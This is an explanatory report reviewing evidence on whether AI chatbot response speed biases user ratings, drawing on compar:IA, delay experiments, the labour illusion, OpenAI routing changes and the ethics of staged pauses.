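# Response speed as a bias in user ratings of AI answers

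## How AI answers are rated and how their response time is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots collect users' ratings of the answers. They use these ratings to rank models, to decide which model should handle which question, and to train new models. The ratings are supposed to reflect how good an answer is, but they may also reflect response time, or latency, which is the time between sending a prompt and receiving the answer.

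Suppose someone asks a chatbot which date falls 90 days after 15 January 2027. A fast model answers 14 April within two seconds, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. A slower model spends forty seconds counting the days and correctly answers 15 April, but by then the user is reading email and clicks nothing. A company that trained its models on clicks like these would teach them to answer quickly, and its data would not show that the quick answer was wrong.

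*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the French government's public chatbot comparison site of the same name, lists response speed as a possible bias but does not measure its effect. People may take a fast answer for a more fluent or reliable one, whatever it contains. They could just as easily take a long pause as a sign of careful work. Finding out which happens, if either does, depends on what counts as a rating and which part of the wait a study measures.

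### Kinds of rating

The most familiar kind is the thumbs rating, an optional positive or negative click on a single answer. Users rate few answers this way. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report that users of a chatbot run by Amazon rated 58 of 1,413 answers in February (about 4%) and 212 of 6,616 in March (about 3%). At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who had an AI assistant in their code editor. The developers rated around 200 of the replies to their roughly 36,000 prompts (0.6%). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public website that generates AI reviews of research papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%).

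Because so few users click, the ratings depend heavily on who does. On the Amazon chatbot, thumbs-down outnumbered thumbs-up by more than five to one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 76% of the thumbs ratings in an October 2024 sample for Anthropic's Claude were positive, but warns that people who click are a self-selected group. Claude's users may well have been happier than Amazon's, or different sorts of people may click in the two places. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

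Zhao and colleagues found that users seemed more satisfied after an update to the Amazon chatbot, judging by their thumbs ratings. The team then used automated scores of answer quality to predict satisfaction for a much larger sample of questions, most of them unrated. Predicted satisfaction fell after the update. The prediction has weaknesses, so this does not prove the thumbs ratings wrong, but it is a reason to doubt them. Optional ratings are especially awkward for studying speed because a user who gives up during a long wait leaves no rating.

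In a blind vote, a user chooses between two answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them. On compar:IA, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only afterwards. Visitors can also attach labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect" to their choice, or react to individual messages with a thumb. Voting is much of the point of such a site, so visitors give feedback far more often than users of ordinary products click a thumb. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a final vote in 36% of compar:IA conversations and a reaction to at least one message in 13%. But the setting is somewhat artificial. Termignon and colleagues point out that visitors with no real task to finish may send short, simple prompts to test the models.

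Researchers who want everyone's opinion can run a survey. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small trial of an AI agent for analysing genetic data, in which the organisers asked eleven participants for feedback on every analysis they completed. They received 96 submissions from 111 conversations, and the paper's figures show coverage of at least 67% for each participant. Surveys largely solve the problem of missing ratings, but they are hard to run on millions of people, and participants know they are being studied.

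Companies can also infer satisfaction from users' behaviour, without asking for ratings. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge the mood of each developer's next prompt, assuming that a message such as "this doesn't work" refers to the previous answer. The model labelled about 7% of prompts negative and 1% positive, so this method yielded feedback roughly thirteen times as often as thumbs ratings did. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's 75% of the time. They caution that mood depends on what the user believes about an answer, and that a correct answer can frustrate someone who doesn't understand it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports the same imbalance in public chat logs, with frequent negative feedback in users' later messages and very little praise.

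A simpler behavioural measure is continuation, meaning whether the user sends another message after an answer. It is the only measure here that exists for every answer, but it is hard to interpret. Users may stop because they have what they need or because they are fed up, and they may continue because they are interested or because the first answer failed. In the Google data, conversations with a negative mood lasted about ten turns and those with a positive mood about six, so a long conversation was, if anything, a bad sign. Continuation is better evidence about speed when a study compares similar answers that took different amounts of time, because the ordinary reasons for stopping should then be about equally common for the faster and slower answers.

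### What counts as response time

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means that the text appears piece by piece as the model writes it. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. The wait therefore has two parts. Time to first token is the wait until the first piece appears on screen. After that the writing pace, in tokens per second, determines how long the rest takes:

total time = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second)

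An answer of 500 tokens that starts after 2 seconds and arrives at 25 tokens a second is complete after 22 seconds. If the same answer starts after 9 seconds, it is complete after 29. Most people read much more slowly than 25 tokens a second, so the 20 seconds of writing may barely delay them, but they have nothing to read until the first word appears. Two answers with the same total time can therefore feel quite different if one starts later than the other.

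Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they start the answer, and some services display that reasoning while others hide it. "First token" can therefore mean the first piece of reasoning or the first piece of the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, reports the two separately. In its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, "time to first token" stops at the first reasoning token if the service returns one, and "time to first answer token" includes all the reasoning. Since November 2026, the company's "output speed" has covered the whole request, including the initial wait, so it no longer measures the pace at which a user sees words appear.

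Reasoning has made waits longer and much more varied, because developers now let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026 and already has a successor, offers five levels of effort. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, the time to first answer token is about 3 seconds at the lowest level, 6 at the default, 37 at "high" and 200 at the maximum. Output speed barely changes between levels, so nearly all of the extra wait comes from extra reasoning. The model's score on Artificial Analysis' general benchmark rises from 43 to 57 over the same range, although the step from 37 seconds to 97 does not raise it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar spread. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it produced eleven times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest.

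Studies of waiting differ in which stretch of time they measure, so a result about the wait for the first word may not hold for the wait for the last. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied the time to first token and kept the writing pace constant in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. The compar:IA logs run from when the server sends a request to when it receives the last piece of the answer, excluding the time taken to reach the visitor's browser. The site also holds both answers back until both models have begun, so a visitor waits equally long for the first word of each, and only the rest of the delivery can differ.

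### Speed bias, and why a raw correlation misleads

In this report, speed bias means that users rate the same answer higher when it arrives faster. It does not include rating differences caused by the text, such as when a fast model wins votes because it writes better, or when a model with less time to think writes a worse answer and gets a worse rating.

Higher ratings for fast answers don't by themselves show speed bias, because hard questions tend to get slow answers and may also get poor ratings. The invented figures below describe 2,000 rated answers from a chatbot whose users ignore speed.

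| Questions | Fast answers | Thumbs-up | Slow answers | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Hard | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 1,000 | 660 (66%) |

Fast and slow answers do equally well on easy questions, and also on hard ones. Yet fast answers are 18 points ahead in the bottom row, because most of them went to easy questions. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both response time and ratings, which makes them correlated without one causing the other.

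Confounding can also hide a bias toward fast answers, or make users seem to prefer slow ones. Long answers take longer to write, and voters like them. On compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won about 14 percentage points more often. Reasoning models are both slow and strong, which has the same effect. An analyst can try to adjust for length and model, but nobody records exactly how hard a question was, so some confounding is likely to remain.

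Researchers have found three ways around this. The most direct is to randomize the delay. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant and randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers were not identical, but with random assignment no group should have got systematically better ones. However, the researchers had to set the tasks, and people with an assignment to finish will probably tolerate a wait that would make them switch to something else at home.

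Another design delivers identical text in two ways. From March 2026, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer when a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, and a random draw partly determined when it did so. This let Chen and colleagues compare votes for the same text when it streamed onto the screen and when it appeared almost at once. The design controls for wording more tightly than any other approach, but it also changes two things at once, because the stored answer was faster and the visitor never saw it being written.

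The remaining design uses delays caused by server load. On a busy day, a model takes longer than usual to produce a similar answer, for reasons unrelated to the user. For each answer, Chen and colleagues measured how slow the same model was for other visitors that day and used only the part of the delay that this explained. They analyzed 324,029 real conversations this way. The design assumes that busy days do not bring different people or questions, and that load affects users only through the wait. The evidence supports the first assumption reasonably well, since prompts were not longer on busy days and visitors were not more experienced. The second is less certain because answers contained somewhat less reasoning text when servers were busy, though the main estimates changed little when the researchers dropped their adjustments for length and reasoning. A typical swing in load increased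 response times by only about 10%, so this design is better at detecting the effect of ordinary slowdowns than of very long waits.

### From ratings to rankings, training and routing

A site that collects blind votes has to turn many thousands of choices between pairs into one ranking. compar:IA and Arena, the comparison site that began as Chatbot Arena, both use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a score, q, and assumes that

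P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Models with equal scores each win half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, A wins about 73% of votes, rising to 88% if it is 2 higher. The site chooses the scores that best fit the recorded votes, so q can reflect anything that affects votes, including things other than the quality of the text. If two models wrote equally well but one won 55% of the votes purely because of how its answers reached the screen, its score would be 0.2 higher.

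Ratings also affect systems that users never see, such as reward models and routers. A reward model learns from ratings to predict how much people will like an answer, and developers use its predictions to train or select other AI models. A router selects which model answers each question, or how much reasoning the question gets. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 chose between a fast, cheap model and a slower, more capable one.

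## The view that users reward fast answers

The simplest argument for this view is that waiting takes up users' time. With GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort level, a person who asks twenty questions a day waits about a minute in total for the answers to begin. At its highest level, the wait is more than an hour. Long pauses also break concentration, since someone who turns to email while waiting then has to remember where they were. If a thumbs-up means "this helped me", a user is right to rate the faster of two equally good answers higher, because it helped more.

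The other argument is that people take slowness in a machine as a sign of trouble. With ordinary software they are often right, because a web page that hangs has usually lost its connection or hit an overloaded server. According to earlier research reviewed in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), when two people talk, a reply begins to feel unnatural after about two seconds, and a silence of more than four suggests that communication has broken down. The paper also reports that people waiting for a slow robot or virtual character sometimes assume an error has occurred, or take a silence of about five seconds as a "no".

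The two arguments predict different reactions to a slow answer. If waiting is merely a nuisance, users will complain but still believe the answer, whereas if they take the wait as a sign of a problem, they will think the answer itself is worse. Either reaction could lower a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because users can't rate speed separately.

### Slow predictions from algorithms

The best evidence that people treat an algorithm's slowness as a sign of poor quality predates ChatGPT. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow Response Times Undermine Trust in Algorithmic (but Not Human) Predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants and 14,184 observations. Participants evaluated predictions that an algorithm or a human had generated quickly or slowly. They judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged slow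 predictions from humans more accurate.

Efendić and colleagues trace the difference to how hard people think the task is. Participants took a slow response as a sign of effort, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Because they thought prediction was hard for people but easy for algorithms, they expected effort to improve a person's prediction but to make an algorithm's neither better nor worse. On its own, this explains why a slow response doesn't help an algorithm, but it explains less well why a slow response hurts one.

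It is unclear how far the finding applies to chatbots. Nobody can check a prediction when it is made, so participants had to rely on cues such as speed, whereas chatbot users have paragraphs of text to judge. It is also unclear whether slowness would lower or raise a chatbot's ratings. The finding implies that it would lower them among users who think of the chatbot as a calculator and raise them among users who think of it as a colleague working on a hard problem. Many chatbots now display a "thinking" label while they reason, which may encourage users to see them as colleagues. Participants in 2020 had no experience of such products.

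### Delay experiments with conversational AI

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QoNext*, tested delays in written answers directly. More than 70 native speakers of Chinese and English rated prepared answers, which a program displayed token by token at 100, 20 or 10 tokens a second. The text also paused for 3, 5 or 7 seconds, either at the start or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Because the answers were prepared in advance, slow delivery could not change their wording. After removing outliers, the researchers had 15,174 ratings.

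Most participants tolerated a pause of 3 seconds. Pauses of 5 and 7 seconds clearly lowered the ratings, and the share of very low ratings grew substantially at 7 seconds. The position of the pause affected ratings less than its length did, but a pause near the beginning or end lowered them slightly more than one in the middle.

Writing pace affected ratings more than pauses did. Ratings were high and consistent at 100 tokens a second, the fastest pace, and dropped sharply at 10, the slowest. An English answer in this experiment was 300–400 characters long, or roughly 90 tokens, so it took about one second to write at the fastest pace and nine at the slowest. A typical adult reads perhaps five or six tokens a second, so even the slowest text appeared faster than most people could read it, and the lower ratings can't simply have been due to readers waiting for more words.

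Every answer in the experiment contained a pause of at least 3 seconds, so the results cannot show how a short wait compares with none. More importantly, Guo and colleagues intended their main rating, "overall impression", to combine content quality with service efficiency, so a participant who marked down a slow answer was using the scale correctly. A thumbs button comes with no such instruction, so users may differ in whether they count speed.

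The pause also had little effect compared with everything else. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the overall impression of each answer, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.898 with the real scores. When they removed the component that handled the pause's length and position, the correlation fell to 0.896.

Maslych and colleagues studied speech, where silence is more awkward. In their study, 54 university participants talked in virtual reality to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum, for instance to return a shirt or check in to a room. A language model generated the characters' replies live. Characters began to speak after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds, and the researchers rotated the delays so that each character was fast for some participants and slow for others. In a third of the conversations, the character waited in silence. In the rest, it either displayed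 a loading icon with a sound or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

Participants preferred the fast characters. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite of the nine, and 33 chose one that replied after 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. If delay had made no difference, each speed would have received about 18 choices on each question. Participants didn't know that the experiment varied speed, but 25 of them cited quick replies as a reason for choosing their favourite.

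They also agreed less often that slow characters were "reliable, competent, and interactive". This is ambiguous evidence for the symptom argument, because the question combines three qualities, and a character that stares at you for six seconds is less interactive. The effect was also modest. Excluding variation due to the other factors in the design, delay accounted for 42% of the variation in how quick the characters seemed and 6.5% of the variation in this competence score. When the characters waited in silence, going from 1.5 to 4 seconds made them seem slower but did not significantly change any other rating. The other declines appeared at 6.5 seconds. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where ratings held up at 3 seconds and fell at 5.

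An older case suggests that much smaller delays can matter in speech. *Athena* (Harrison, Juraska and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that the team entered in a competition for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. In April 2020 the team switched on a new module for generating replies. The chatbot did not yet use the module's replies, but the module added 300–400 milliseconds to its response time. Ratings drifted down between 17 and 22 April and recovered on 23 April, when the team switched the module off. Users began to complain about slow replies, which nobody had done in the previous four weeks, and the competing chatbots showed no similar dip in ratings.

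This is suggestive, but Harrison and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the delay caused the drop, because the ratings were noisy and usually fell at weekends. The module also sometimes timed out, so some users may have waited much longer than the average wait. On 20 April, in the middle of the slow week, the team improved the way Athena combined its different sources of replies. They credit this change with raising the average rating from 3.5 to 3.6, so it may explain part of the recovery. Despite this uncertainty, the team abandoned another text generator, which they had trained to talk about video games, because it slowed Athena down even more.

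### What the operators of AI services expect and do

Other operators share the Athena team's concern. Termignon and colleagues, who built compar:IA, warn that slow answers "may negatively impact user preference independently of content quality". They suspect that waiting affects visitors' attention, but Chen and colleagues later found that longer waits on the site had little effect on votes there.

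On 11 December 2025, four months after launching the GPT-5 router, OpenAI stopped using it for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. After the change, these users got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice".

*OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article in The Decoder, summarises two other explanations reported by WIRED. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by user feedback, free and Go subscribers preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter, not named in The Decoder's summary, said the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers because reasoning models can take minutes to work through a question. OpenAI did not blame the wait, and its statement could equally refer to the tone or length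 of the answers.

Cost may also have played a part. The Decoder notes that reasoning models are expensive to run, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the router raised their use among free users from under 1% to 7%. The added expense gave OpenAI a reason to end the routing for people who pay little or nothing, regardless of whether they minded the wait. The low figure before the router also doesn't prove that free users had rejected reasoning models, since most people don't know that ChatGPT contains different models.

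OpenAI was more explicit about speed a month later. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the thinking time on two settings of its reasoning model, saying "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut on 3 February "based on testing". The company did not say whether it had observed this preference in ratings, usage or both. It describes such changes as part of continuing experiments to balance answer quality against speed.

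Since then, OpenAI has largely removed automatic routing from ChatGPT. In March 2026 it moved the feature into a settings menu for paying users, and on 14 September it retired the feature for the Plus and Pro plans, except where ChatGPT switches models for safety reasons. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a system in which users mostly choose how much ChatGPT thinks. Subscribers to the larger plans set this with a slider, and free and Go users select "Think" for harder questions. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that adds thinking automatically.

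OpenAI has also dealt with the wait in other ways. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning, so users see the first words sooner, though the full answer may not finish any sooner. The company now sells speed too, and only the $500-a-month plan among its three Pro plans includes the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra for work and coding tasks. That plan also has the largest usage allowance, so its price does not show what customers would pay for speed alone.

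So OpenAI probably believes that long waits discourage users, and it has far more data than any outside researcher. But its public evidence concerns usage and general preference, and does not show that people rate the same answer lower when it arrives more slowly.

### GPT-5's rank and its reasoning effort

Blind votes seem to offer more direct support. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a comparison site called Showdown. It occasionally interrupts people who are chatting with a model and asks them to choose between that model's next answer and another's. The *SEAL Showdown* blog post on GPT-5 gives the model's rank among 22 entries at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort appeared to lower its rank, although it generally improves results on other benchmarks.

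| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Rank with style adjustment | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 |
| High | 21 | 20 |

The votes can be evidence about speed only if voters could see the wait. They could in SEAL Showdown, where both answers stream in real time and Scale AI records the difference in their loading times, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

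However, the same report's data make speed bias a poor explanation. Scale AI's style adjustment is meant to remove the influence of length, formatting and loading time. In its data, slower answers won more votes than faster ones of similar length and formatting, so the adjustment lowers slow models' scores. GPT-5's steep fall in the first column may therefore come partly from the adjustment. In the second column, which uses unadjusted votes, low and medium effort tie and high effort is only two places behind. Scale AI ranks each model by counting how many rivals are clearly ahead of it, so a two-place gap may reflect a very small difference.

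Other slow models did well in the unadjusted ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place with two other models, which would be unlikely if users strongly disliked waiting. Scale AI also ran a follow-up in which annotators wrote prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents, some of which were also reasoning models. People may simply have disliked the way GPT-5 wrote, and higher effort may have made its writing worse.

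### A fast wrong answer against a slow right one

Speed bias would be most worrying if it led people to choose a fast wrong answer over a slow right one. Most of the evidence above cannot show whether this happens, because it concerns how much people enjoyed an interaction or whether they came back.

QoNext comes closest to testing this view, because Guo and colleagues varied accuracy as well as delivery. They prepared four answers to each of 54 questions, varying whether the answers were accurate and whether they were concise or rambling. Accuracy affected ratings more than anything else they tested. Accurate answers clustered near the top of the scale, while inaccurate ones consistently scored poorly and had a clear upper limit on their ratings, even when delivered quickly.

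Participants also scored each answer's content and responsiveness separately. Overall impression correlated at 0.93 with the content score and 0.47 with the responsiveness score. Content and responsiveness were even more weakly correlated with each other, so participants could evidently rate an answer as slow without rating it as bad. This counts against the idea that people take a wait as a sign of poor quality, at least when they can read the answer and rate its responsiveness separately.

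But the errors in this experiment were easy to see, because Guo and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the differences in content and their inaccurate answers contained substantial factual or logical flaws. Real mistakes are often harder to spot. Someone who asks for the date 90 days from now and doesn't count the days can't tell that the answer is off by one day. If users don't know that an answer is wrong, its inaccuracy can't limit how highly they rate it.

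A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose two answers to a question differ only in speed and correctness, and the faster one is wrong. Voters who notice the error choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Those who don't notice choose the faster answer 55% of the time, a mild speed bias. If p is the share of voters who notice, the wrong answer's share of the vote is

0.10p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 − 0.45p

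With a mild speed bias, a faster but wrong answer wins a majority only if fewer than about 11% of voters spot the error. If the voters who miss the error choose the faster answer 70% of the time, that threshold rises to 33%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a mild speed bias would reward wrong answers mainly on questions where very few users can spot the mistake.

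## The view that users reward answers that seem to take effort

In some studies, people instead rated an answer higher because they had to wait for it. Wen Yin, who worked on the delay experiment by Tan and colleagues, gave WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, the example of a friend who gives advice without stopping to think. The advice may seem less thoughtful because it came so quickly. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2004 in which people similarly rated a poem or painting more highly after hearing that it had taken longer to make.

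If users reward answers that seem to take effort, they will rate a slow answer higher than the same answer delivered quickly. The higher rating would be a mistake whenever the delay has nothing to do with the answer, such as when the server is busy.

### The labour illusion

The best-known evidence comes from websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) asked 266 people to search for a flight on an imitation travel site. Some got their results at once, and the others waited 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone got the same flight results.

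Participants then rated the value of the service on a seven-point scale. Among those who waited, the average rating was 5.36 when the site displayed its work and 4.96 when it did not. Buell and Norton call this effect the labour illusion, because the mere appearance of work makes people value a service more. With or without the display, ratings tended to fall as the wait grew from 10 seconds to 60.

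In another experiment, 118 people tried two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton attribute the effect to gratitude. People who saw the display thought the site had made more effort for them, so they felt more grateful and valued the service more. The actual amount of work seemed to matter little, since people did not value the service significantly more when it searched 36 sites instead of 3.

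The display could also lower ratings. On an imitation dating site, 280 people received a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. When the photo was attractive, a 15-second wait with a display of the search scored 4.06, against 3.34 for an instant result, though the difference was only marginally significant. When the photo was unattractive, the same wait and display scored 2.47, against 3.24 for the instant result. Apparently people think less of a service when it shows its effort but gives a poor result.

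A chatbot that shows its effort might get lower ratings for doing so when users can see that its answer is poor. If users don't notice the error, as with a date that is off by one day, showing effort would presumably raise the ratings of a wrong answer as much as those of a right one.

The "thinking" text in many chatbots is a display of this kind. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *Watching AI Think*, asking 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had brought up difficult feelings. One group received advice without thinking text. The other two first saw five seconds of "thinking" in which the chatbot said it aimed either to give emotional support or to draw on expert knowledge. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups.

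The chatbot with expert thinking scored 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for the one with no thinking text. Emotional thinking made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic. Neither kind of thinking significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again.

The group without thinking text also had no added five-second wait, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the wait. But the two kinds of thinking text took equally long and had different effects, so the wording probably mattered. Some participants said the chatbot was taking its time to answer them seriously, while others found the display fake or too slow. A few felt let down when emotional thinking text led to plain advice, which resembles the reaction to the unattractive match.

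### Silent waits before a chatbot's answer

Tan and colleagues tested whether a wait helps when users see no work being done. The 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling in the missing section of an article. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to quit a marketing job and become an artist. Each person completed three tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

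Depending on their group, participants saw only a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the answers streamed at 25 tokens a second. At the end, they rated the answers as a whole on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The average usefulness rating was 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9. According to the paper's abstract, 2-second answers also seemed less useful than 20-second ones, but the results do not show a significant difference between the two. Ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ significantly on either quality.

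These effects are small. Excluding variation due to the type of task, delay accounted for 3.7% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3.2% in usefulness (measured by partial eta squared). The type of task had a much larger effect on usefulness, at 13%. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings (clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and whether the answers met expectations).

The finding on usefulness is also the less certain of the two. If the seven ratings varied independently, there was roughly an 18% chance that at least one would show an effect this strong by luck. The researchers also excluded 63 people after random assignment because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This can make groups less comparable, though these ended up almost equal in size.

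Whatever the delay, participants sent a similar number of prompts, copied text about as often, and reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

Only 27% of participants in the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. The researchers asked the 140 people who noticed how the delay had affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The question mentioned thoughtfulness, which may have encouraged the answer about thinking.

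Other participants took the wait as a sign of trouble, as the opposing view predicts. About 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits and in advice tasks. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet had cut out, and another said they sent fewer prompts because they were annoyed. A further 14% said, in effect, that a wait was acceptable if the answer was good, though people doing advice tasks rarely said this after waiting 20 seconds.

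In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote a new answer to each participant's own prompts, so the groups used the same model but did not read the same answers. Press coverage suggested that the answers were the same. WSN reported "identical output across conditions", and NYU Tandon's press release, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

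Participants may have rated slower answers higher because those answers were better. Some said they put more information into each prompt to avoid another wait, which may have improved the answers. Only 12 people described changing how they prompted because of the delay, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The paper's analysis counts prompts but does not compare the quality of the answers, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

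Tan and colleagues cite two earlier findings that fit their own. In one, people using an image generator sometimes rated identical pictures higher after a longer wait. In the other, people judged an algorithm more accurate when it was slow, the reverse of what Efendić and colleagues found. However, Chen and colleagues found that waiting had little effect on votes on compar:IA.

### Intercom's delay experiment

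Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has tested delays on people with real problems to solve. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025), by an Intercom employee, describes a late-2024 experiment on Fin, the company's AI support agent. Fin answered a random 90% of conversations as usual and took an extra 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds in 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of them respectively. Intercom chose these shares to roughly match Fin's natural slowdowns, so that nobody would notice the experiment.

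The share of conversations that Fin resolved rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from what Intercom calls assumed resolutions, in which a user receives an answer, gives no negative feedback and doesn't ask for a human. A user who gave up and left could count as one, so Intercom had expected the increase.

Confirmed resolutions, where the user also says that the last answer helped, rose by about 0.4 points at the longer delays, though Intercom had expected them to fall. Negative feedback did not increase. Satisfaction survey scores showed no clear change, although more people answered the survey after long delays.

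The company ran two more tests. In one, it slowed down an older bot that doesn't use a language model and normally replies much faster than Fin. In the other, after an unrelated change had made Fin 2 seconds faster, it also tested a version with that change and a 2-second delay. According to Tabacof, both gave similar results.

Tabacof doesn't state how many conversations the experiment included or give confidence intervals, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is. This matters most for the 0.4-point rise, because small differences take a lot of data to detect. If 10% of conversations normally end in a confirmed resolution, the group with a 20-second delay would need about 22,500 conversations to distinguish a 0.4-point rise from chance. That group received 1% of the traffic, so the whole experiment would need more than two million conversations. Pooling the longer delays would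 reduce this number, and the follow-up tests make a fluke less likely.

Tabacof's best explanation is that a longer wait makes a reply seem more human or more effortful. In support, the article cites complaints that Fin answers emails suspiciously fast. It also describes a test in which showing detailed status messages while Fin was "thinking" slightly reduced confirmed resolutions. If users rewarded visible effort, an effect known as the labour illusion, the messages should have helped. The result fits better with the idea that people like Fin more when it seems human.

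People may also be unusually patient in customer support, because the alternative is often a much longer wait. Intercom says on its help page about Fin's speed that human support can be a hundred times slower.

Despite these results, Intercom made Fin faster. By 14 March 2025, its median time to first token was 7 seconds, 60% below its peak. Intercom charges per resolution, so it stood to earn more from a slower Fin. Tabacof argues that Fin's business customers might welcome a few more resolutions but would much prefer their users to have a good experience.

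### Whether deliberate delays deceive users

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some answers down and adjust the pace to the task. In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) calls this unethical, arguing that it would trick people into believing a chatbot is considering their question more carefully than it is. Some websites already use fake progress bars to make a report seem worth paying for. Elgan thinks the practice is worse in chatbots because many people already believe that chatbots think, and he would rather researchers correct that belief than exploit it.

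Tan and colleagues anticipate much of this objection in their paper. They warn that novices may trust slow answers too much and that a staged pause can be deceptive. They recommend that companies explain any delay meant to influence users, or let users control it. Tan also told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Elgan acknowledges the warning about trust but still rejects the recommendation. The experiment offers little support for the worry about trust, since people who waited longer did not report significantly more trust in the answers.

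Buell and Norton made a similar distinction in 2011. It is honest for a travel site to show a 15-second search as it happens, but not to keep the display running after the search has finished. They write that firms should not create the illusion of work merely because they can, and warn that customers who notice the trick may turn against the firm. By this standard, a chatbot may show that it is reasoning for as long as it is doing so.

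Intercom has explored subtler ways of making Fin seem human, such as replacing "thinking…" with a typing indicator and removing unnecessary mentions of "AI agent" from the screen. Tabacof says such changes must stay within legal and moral limits, and cites a Californian law against bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A typing indicator could give some users the impression that Fin is human, even without an explicit claim.

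The best argument for deliberate delay is that a pause can give people time to think. Tan and colleagues cite research in which delays made people less likely to rely on an AI's advice when they shouldn't. Their own experiment adds little evidence, because only five participants, all in the 9-second group, described using the wait productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next question.

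A company could be open about a delay of this kind, because people can use a pause to think even if they know it is deliberate. A delay meant to make an answer seem more thoughtful would probably stop working once users knew the company was holding back a finished answer. Elgan's later column, *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026), proposes that chatbots keep human-like features off until the user explicitly turns them on. If a fake pause would not work when users had knowingly turned it on, the company benefits from it only when users don't know about it.

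## The view that how an answer appears matters more than how long it takes

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published evidence that, at least on a comparison site, whether an answer unfolds on screen or appears all at once matters more than how long it takes. Their three studies of chatbot users are the most direct field test of speed bias so far. The worry that users reward fast answers and the evidence that they sometimes reward slow ones both rest on the assumption that people respond to the length of the wait.

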